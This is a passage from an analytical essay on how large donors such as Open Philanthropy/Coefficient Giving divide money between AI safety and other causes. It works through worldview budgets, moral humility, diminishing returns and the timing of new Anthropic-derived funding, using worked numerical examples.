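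The new money can help critics even if none of it reaches them. If Anthropic's staff fund more technical research, other donors can move some of their technical grants to policy groups and independent evaluators. The same replacement makes outside money look less useful, but here it helps the field. It depends on those donors being willing to fund criticism, and Good Ventures' caution about policy work has been one of the firmest limits on the largest funder. Outspoken policy groups may therefore stay short of money for longer than the rest of the field.

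### Whether later money can repair earlier shortfalls

If a large sum arrives in 2027, the earlier shortage looks worse in one respect, because each later dollar will do less good than a dollar would have done in 2024. Coefficient Giving's own figure, the smaller donors that McAleese counted, and the most that Longview could have directed add up to about $220 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy's comparison with climate philanthropy implies a larger total, between $450 million and $750 million. The plans for 2026 come to about $1.77 billion, eight times the first figure but about two to four times the second. If opportunities were equally good in both years, the last dollar in 2024 did between two and eight times as much good as the last dollar in 2026 under logarithmic returns, or about two to four times as much under Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns.

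However, opportunities were not equally good. Better AI models have made technical research more productive, and nothing was lost by delaying grants for experiments that were impossible in 2024. If better models made each dollar four times as productive at the same level of spending, then by Karnofsky's guess the delay caused no loss, even with the lowest total for 2024. Berger thinks returns to technical work rose, but nobody has measured by how much.

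Jeff Kaufman, a long-time donor in effective altruism, argued that people should give before an Anthropic share sale instead of waiting for it, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. He thought that promising groups were short of money and that early gifts would help them grow enough to use the later billions well. Kaufman expected the sale around June 2027. It came seven months earlier, but most of the money will still become available around the time he expected.

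In the earlier example of a field that builds its own capacity, the capped field stayed about a year and a half behind because each dollar spent added 50 cents of capacity with or without the cap. If new donors concentrated on training and new organisations, so that each dollar added 80 cents, the capped field would grow by 80% a year and catch up with where it would have been without the cap in between three and four years. These numbers are invented, and the uncapped field could have spent its money the same way. Still, the example suggests that extra money can close the gap only if donors spend it differently, and that even then it takes years.

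New funding can't undo some losses. A policy group that nobody founded in 2023 couldn't advise on a law that passed in 2024, and a researcher who changed careers after a refused application may not come back. The dates in the Anthropic prospectus also matter to anyone who expects transformative AI by 2028. The founders may not be free to give away most of their shares until November 2027, and grantmakers will then need time to find projects. FTX's collapse, which ended funding expected over the same decade, is a reason not to count on the founders' money before it arrives.

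## Moral humility as a reason to accept a gap

A defender of worldview budgets can accept that the next dollar would do more good in AI safety, as estimated under the AI safety worldview, and still think the division was right. The estimate depends on values that other thoughtful people reject, and a funder who isn't sure who is right may knowingly accept the gap in marginal value rather than give most of the money to one worldview.

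Karnofsky gave two arguments for this in 2016. One treats worldviews as competing guesses about how to do the most good, and the other as people who want different things.

### Splitting the money to do the most good

The expected-value argument assumes that returns diminish steeply within each worldview and that the funder is deeply unsure which worldview is best. With diminishing returns alone, Karnofsky's even split among ten worldviews did 14X of good, compared with 10X for backing the favourite. Uncertainty makes the advantage much larger.

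In the post he wrote for Open Philanthropy, he kept the same ten worldviews but supposed that the funder had made two mistakes. One worldview is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, and nobody knows which they are. An even split always puts a tenth of the money into the 1,000X worldview, so it does at least 1,008X of good. A funder who backs only the favourite has a 10% chance of having picked the 1,000X worldview, a 10% chance of having picked the worthless one, and an 80% chance of getting the 5X it expected. Since ten times the money does twice the good, the expected total is

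2 × (0.1 × 1,000X + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 5X) = 208X.

The even split now does nearly five times as much good, but only because the funder doesn't know which worldview is exceptional. A funder who found out could give everything to that worldview and do 2,000X, about twice as much good as the even split. So someone who thinks AI's progress since 2022 shows that AI safety is the exception can use Karnofsky's example to argue for moving money towards it.

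Karnofsky also had to assume that no worldview started far ahead of the others. He described his uncertainty as hard to model formally, and said it led him to see the plausible worldviews as having roughly similar expected value, partly because intelligent people who know the arguments for each worldview still reject it. Unlike him, some people favour the far future even if the arguments for doing so are 99% likely to be wrong, because the payoff would be enormous if they were right. Karnofsky knew of this reasoning. Disagreement among informed people is a fair reason to doubt one's favourite worldview, but his view that the worldviews are roughly equal is a personal judgement, and a critic who doesn't share it has little reason to accept his conclusion.

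### An agreement made before anyone is rich

Karnofsky's other argument applies even if no amount of evidence would make people with different values agree. It uses a "veil of ignorance", an idea best known from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose a rule before they know their position in life, so nobody can choose one that favours themselves. Karnofsky asked what people with different values would agree to do with money if they didn't know which of them would end up rich. He thought they would want the rich one to put some money into each person's most important cause.

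In his example, ten people each care about a different cause, and one of them will get a fortune. If the winner spends it all on their own cause, that cause gets 2X of good and the others get nothing. Each person has a 10% chance of winning, so before the draw each can expect 0.2X for their cause. If the winner has to split the money evenly, every cause gets X whoever wins. The even split halves the good the winner can do for their own cause, but before the draw everyone can expect five times as much for theirs. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share the winnings.

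The benefit comes entirely from diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, each person would expect X with or without the rule. Someone who thinks AI safety could use a whole fortune almost as efficiently as a tenth of it therefore has little reason to sign.

Karnofsky suggested that the rich person might invest more in neglected areas, where the money could transform a field. In 2016 that would have favoured AI safety, which had very few donors. If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff give heavily to AI safety after 2026, the same rule could favour farm animals instead. So the rule doesn't set a fixed share for AI safety.

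This agreement is hypothetical. Karnofsky treated it as a good rule of thumb that deserved some weight, but he offered no way to work out how much.

A related worry is that a few rich people's beliefs decide too much. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, opens by noting that questions about the legitimacy of philanthropy are becoming more pronounced. Tuna saw freedom from voters and shareholders as one of philanthropy's advantages, because it lets donors support research that may take decades to succeed. She didn't conclude that donors should trust their own estimates less. Dividing the money among worldviews would do little for legitimacy, since the same two donors still approve the shares.

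### Doubts about values and doubts about facts

Karnofsky's worldviews combine moral beliefs, such as those about whether people who don't exist yet matter as much as people alive now, with factual beliefs, such as those about whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The two call for different kinds of humility, and new evidence can change the answer to the factual question.

A funder can average over doubts about facts. A grant with a 50% chance of saving ten lives and a 50% chance of saving none saves five lives on average. Averaging over doubts about values is much harder, because the answer can depend on which unit the funder uses. Open Philanthropy worked through this problem for chickens in 2018, and it is even worse for future generations.

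In the same post, Karnofsky put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would come to think preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times what a count of lives saved today implies. Suppose the chance is exactly 10%, and that otherwise the simple count is right. If the funder measures everything in lives saved today, preventing extinction is worth on average

0.1 × 1 trillion + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 100 billion

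times the simple count. Now let the funder measure everything in extinctions prevented. The simple count is worth a trillionth of a unit on one view and a whole unit on the other, which averages 0.9. Preventing extinction is then worth only about 1.1 times the simple count. The beliefs are the same in both calculations, yet one sends nearly all the money to reducing extinction risk and the other barely favours it.

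Moral humility is the best reason for refusing to put AI safety and health on a common scale. Critics who say that equalizing marginal value would give AI safety more money must first choose a unit for comparing the two, and a funder who is unsure about values has no neutral way to choose one.

However, the funders also had more ordinary doubts. In Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter, Berger recalls that he was glad his colleagues worked on AI risk but was "initially skeptical" that the work was as important or tractable as they believed. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow down, and it didn't. People who expected powerful AI soon had predicted much more accurately than he had. Tuna gave a similar account in the Stanford PACS interview. She cared most about global health, and came to feel the urgency of AI by watching evidence of progress accumulate and trusting the colleagues closest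 to it.

Neither Berger nor Tuna mentions a change of mind about future generations. Their doubts were about how fast AI would improve and whether grants could help. A funder is right to be humble about such questions, but should become less so as evidence comes in. If these doubts kept the AI budget low before 2024, they would explain a gap but not justify it afterwards. It isn't clear that the doubts had this effect, because Berger spent most of those years on health, and Tuna says she gave the AI staff the freedom to act on their own judgement.

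Berger also qualified his new view, noting that expecting recent trends to continue is how bubbles form. A funder who is humble about facts should therefore keep some doubt about rapid progress too.

Karnofsky saw insurance against this kind of mistake as one benefit of spreading money across causes. He wrote in 2016 that if a worldview looked much stronger in ten years, the funder would be glad to already have staff who could expand its giving quickly. AI turned out to be such a cause, but Open Philanthropy didn't have enough AI grantmakers when it needed them. Karnofsky had also thought that a cause could get most of the benefit from one full-time employee with one to three others helping. That was probably too few people for a field that might have to grow tenfold.

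### Minimums and maximums

Most figures in Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan were minimums. Long-term causes would probably get at least half the money. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for about five years. If the other budgets together provided less than 10% for straightforward charity, Open Philanthropy would make up the difference.

Karnofsky's reasons for the 10% were mostly about character. He would have been uncomfortable giving little or nothing to proven ways of helping poor people in order to save money for speculative projects, including work on AI. He thought such gifts were a costly and clear sign of good values. Other board members worried more that, without them, the organisation might deceive itself about its ambitious projects. A moderate sum satisfies all these concerns. Karnofsky thought less than 1% was clearly too little, and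 more than half clearly too much if other grants seemed likely to do far more good.

These minimums left plenty of room for AI safety. In 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave away about $750 million, they would have required about $75 million for straightforward charity and $100 million for policy and science. Together these are at most 23% of the total, because a single grant could count towards more than one minimum. The remaining $575 million was several times what AI safety received that year, however that is counted.

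Minimums for several worldviews do add up to a maximum for each. If a funder backs n worldviews and guarantees each a share f, the most that any one of them can get is

1 − (n − 1)f.

Coefficient Giving now describes four worldviews, so if it guaranteed each one 10% of its budget out of moral humility, a single worldview could still receive up to 70%. AI safety and biosecurity together received about 42% of its money in 2025, before counting policy grants. Such guarantees would have limited AI safety funding that year only if they had been much larger, for example 20% or more for each of the other three worldviews.

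By the same reasoning, a minimum can explain only part of the 2026 increase for GiveWell. The original $175 million was a little over 10% of planned giving, close to Karnofsky's figure, but the extra $825 million went far beyond it. A commitment to some ordinary charity wouldn't be enough to justify the increase, though Coefficient Giving could still defend it by giving more weight to the health worldview or by arguing that the health grants were good enough to make.

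A funder might also want an actual ceiling because someone who counts future generations in full can claim that even a doubtful AI grant is worth billions of ordinary ones. With claimed stakes this large, that worldview will win every direct comparison, however weak its evidence, so only a limit on its share can leave money for the others. This argument is hard to dismiss, but it supports a ceiling well above what AI safety received. Open Philanthropy's plan gave the worldview with the most at stake a larger share, though not as large as its own estimates implied.

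Open Philanthropy illustrated its "outlier opportunities" principle with a funder who has $100 million to divide between cage-free campaigns and GiveWell's charities, where the campaigns look 2,500 times as cost-effective. The funder then finds a $1 million opportunity to improve two million years of human life, which is 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's other opportunities but less than half as cost-effective as the campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway. Under the principle, an exceptional opportunity can be funded even when another worldview would otherwise receive all the money. Critics of the caps can apply the same principle to AI grants, since Karnofsky himself wrote that, if his views on AI were right, the present was something of an outlier in the opportunity to improve the long-term future.

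### Shares that stay put

Even if humility sets a sensible share one year, that share need not stay the same. People behind the veil of ignorance would probably reject a fixed share, because they could all do better with a flexible one. Open Philanthropy imagined such a flexible bargain between worldviews, in which each one's share depended on the risk of civilisational collapse.

An invented example shows that both worldviews can gain. They share 100 units of money, and each does good in proportion to the square root of what it gets. The risk is equally likely to turn out high or low, and long-term grants do three times as much good if it is high as if it is low.

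| Agreement | Long-term worldview, average good | Near-term worldview, average good |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units each, whatever the risk | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Long-term gets 70 if the risk is high, 20 if it is low | 14.8 | 7.2 |

A funder can judge a trade between worldviews by each one's own measure of good, without applying either one's values to the other. Sempere's complaint about fixed budgets is therefore harder for a morally humble funder to answer than a demand for more AI safety money. Moral humility can justify refusing to compare two kinds of good, but not refusing a trade that gives more of both. Sempere makes the same complaint about a proposal to follow each moral theory in a share of decisions equal to one's confidence in it. Someone 30% confident in a theory would follow it 30% of the time, and their choices could be inconsistent in the same way.

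AI safety's share of a budget should fall as the funder gets richer, unless something else changes. Karnofsky noted that cash transfers to poor people show little sign of diminishing returns. If a unit of money always does one unit of good as cash transfers, and x units spent on AI safety do 40 ln(x) units of good, then the best AI safety budget is 40 units. That is 40% of a fortune of 100 but only 20% of a fortune of 200, because the extra money does more good as cash transfers. If new evidence doubles the value of AI safety work, the best budget rises to 80 units and the share returns to 40% of the larger fortune.

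By 2026, Coefficient Giving's donors had become richer, and Berger had become convinced that AI mattered more. The larger fortune was a reason to give more to causes that can absorb very large sums, while the evidence about AI was a reason to raise AI's budget. The growth in wealth alone doesn't prove that AI safety deserved a constant or rising share.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for changing budgets slowly were practical, and a funder that was completely certain about its values could share them. With stable budgets, nobody had to compare every grant with every other cause, which would have been difficult because each specialist knew only one field well. Open Philanthropy also believed that raising a budget was much easier than cutting one, which is a reason to start low in a new field. But if AI's budget should go from $50 million to $200 million, raising it by $50 million a year means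 spending $150 million less over the first three years than raising it all at once.

### People alive now

An AI catastrophe would kill people alive now, so AI safety can appeal even to people who don't give great weight to future generations. Much of the case for humility assumes that it can't. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2018 that work on catastrophic risks might be justified by its benefits to the current generation alone.

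Carl Shulman, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues for spending to reduce existential risk without relying on unusual moral claims. US government agencies will spend up to about $4 million to save one American's life, so by that standard the lives of all Americans are worth around $1,300 trillion. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Cutting that risk by a hundredth of its size would then be worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States. Shulman thinks this reduction would cost less than a thousandth of that amount if the money were spent well.

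Shulman's figures imply that a billion dollars would lower existential risk by more than 7 basis points, over ten times the roughly 0.6 that AI safety needs to match malaria nets when only people alive now count. But that comparison depends on his guess about cost. To pass the government's test, a billion dollars would need to lower the risk by only 0.008 basis points. So his argument is a strong one for government spending, but by itself it doesn't show that a philanthropist should move money from malaria to AI.

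Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested the popular claim that extinction risks would be a top priority even for people who don't care about future generations, and concluded that putting those risks ahead of near-term causes may depend on caring about future people.

Diminishing returns are one reason to take that seriously. Suppose the first billion dollars lowers the risk by 10 basis points, and ten times the money lowers it by twice as much. Then AI safety stops beating malaria nets after about $10 billion, counting only people alive now. Philanthropists were far below that total in 2025, but they would reach it within about six years at the rate planned for 2026.

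The date of the catastrophe also matters, because people alive now will gradually die of other causes. The table assumes that everyone lives to 80 and that there are equal numbers of people at every age.

| Years until the catastrophe | Years of life lost per person alive now | Basis points per $1 billion needed to match malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 16 | 1.5 |
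| 50 | 6 | 4.2 |

If the danger is ten years away, ignoring future generations barely changes a donor's answer. If it is fifty years away, most of the victims haven't been born, so it matters whether they count. Two donors who care only about people alive now could therefore disagree about AI safety because one expects dangerous AI much sooner.

This weakens the appeal to moral humility for donors who focus on people. Donors with a near-term worldview who expected a catastrophe soon and trusted the estimates of what grants achieve would want to fund AI safety from that worldview's budget. Open Philanthropy considered a version of the worldview that counts future generations up to 10 or 100 times the number of people alive now, which would make AI safety far easier to justify, but it kept AI grants in a separate portfolio from health. For people-focused donors, the case for that separation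 has to rest mainly on doubts about probabilities. Donors who give hens substantial weight do disagree about values, since by their values the best cage-free campaigns may do more good than AI safety grants even if the danger is close.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The defender can reply that nobody really knows these probabilities, and that a funder should hedge against bad estimates as well as bad values. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows when hedging makes sense for a donor dividing a budget between two causes. A donor who maximises expected good should put everything into one cause. A donor who follows a minimax rule, which seeks the best result in the worst case, should split the money equally. Dividing it in proportion to one's best guess minimises the average squared error.

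Suppose only one of two causes works, with a 60% chance that it is AI safety and a 40% chance that it is health. A donor has 100 units of money, and each unit does one unit of good if it goes to the cause that works.

| Money for AI safety | Average good | Good in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 | 52 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The equal split does 10 fewer units of good on average but removes the chance of achieving nothing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the donor feels about risk. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, because failing to do any good doesn't ruin a foundation the way losing everything ruins an investor. He saw some value in having at least a few successes, though, since a funder with none can't tell whether it is unlucky or incompetent. That is a reason to back several causes, but hardly a reason to give up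 a large amount of good for a guaranteed result.

Uncertainty alone doesn't lower an estimate. If a billion dollars is equally likely to lower risk by 0.1 basis points or by 10, the average is about 5, still eight times the reduction that would make AI safety as cost-effective as malaria nets. A sceptic needs a reason to think that the high estimates are wrong more often than the low ones. One reason is that people who work in the field made most of the high estimates.

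But an expected-value calculation can favour AI safety over malaria nets even for someone who thinks the optimistic estimate is almost certainly wrong. Duffy's most cautious scenario is 0.2 basis points of risk reduction per billion dollars, and Sempere's median is 37. Giving Sempere's figure a weight of just over 1%, and Duffy's the rest, raises the average to 0.6, which is enough to favour AI safety. Small chances of harm matter in the same way, since another 1% chance that the money raises the risk by 37 basis points would cancel the gain.

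A reasonable funder may refuse to allocate hundreds of millions of dollars on the basis of a 1% guess. That refusal is the most defensible form of humility about facts, and it is close to Karnofsky's distrust of calculations built on numbers with little evidence behind them. But it becomes harder to defend as the evidence improves. A funder could justify a small AI budget this way in 2016, when few people had studied the problem and the technology was far weaker. By 2025, when researchers could test the behaviour of capable AI systems directly, the funder would have needed to explain which of its doubts remained despite the new evidence.
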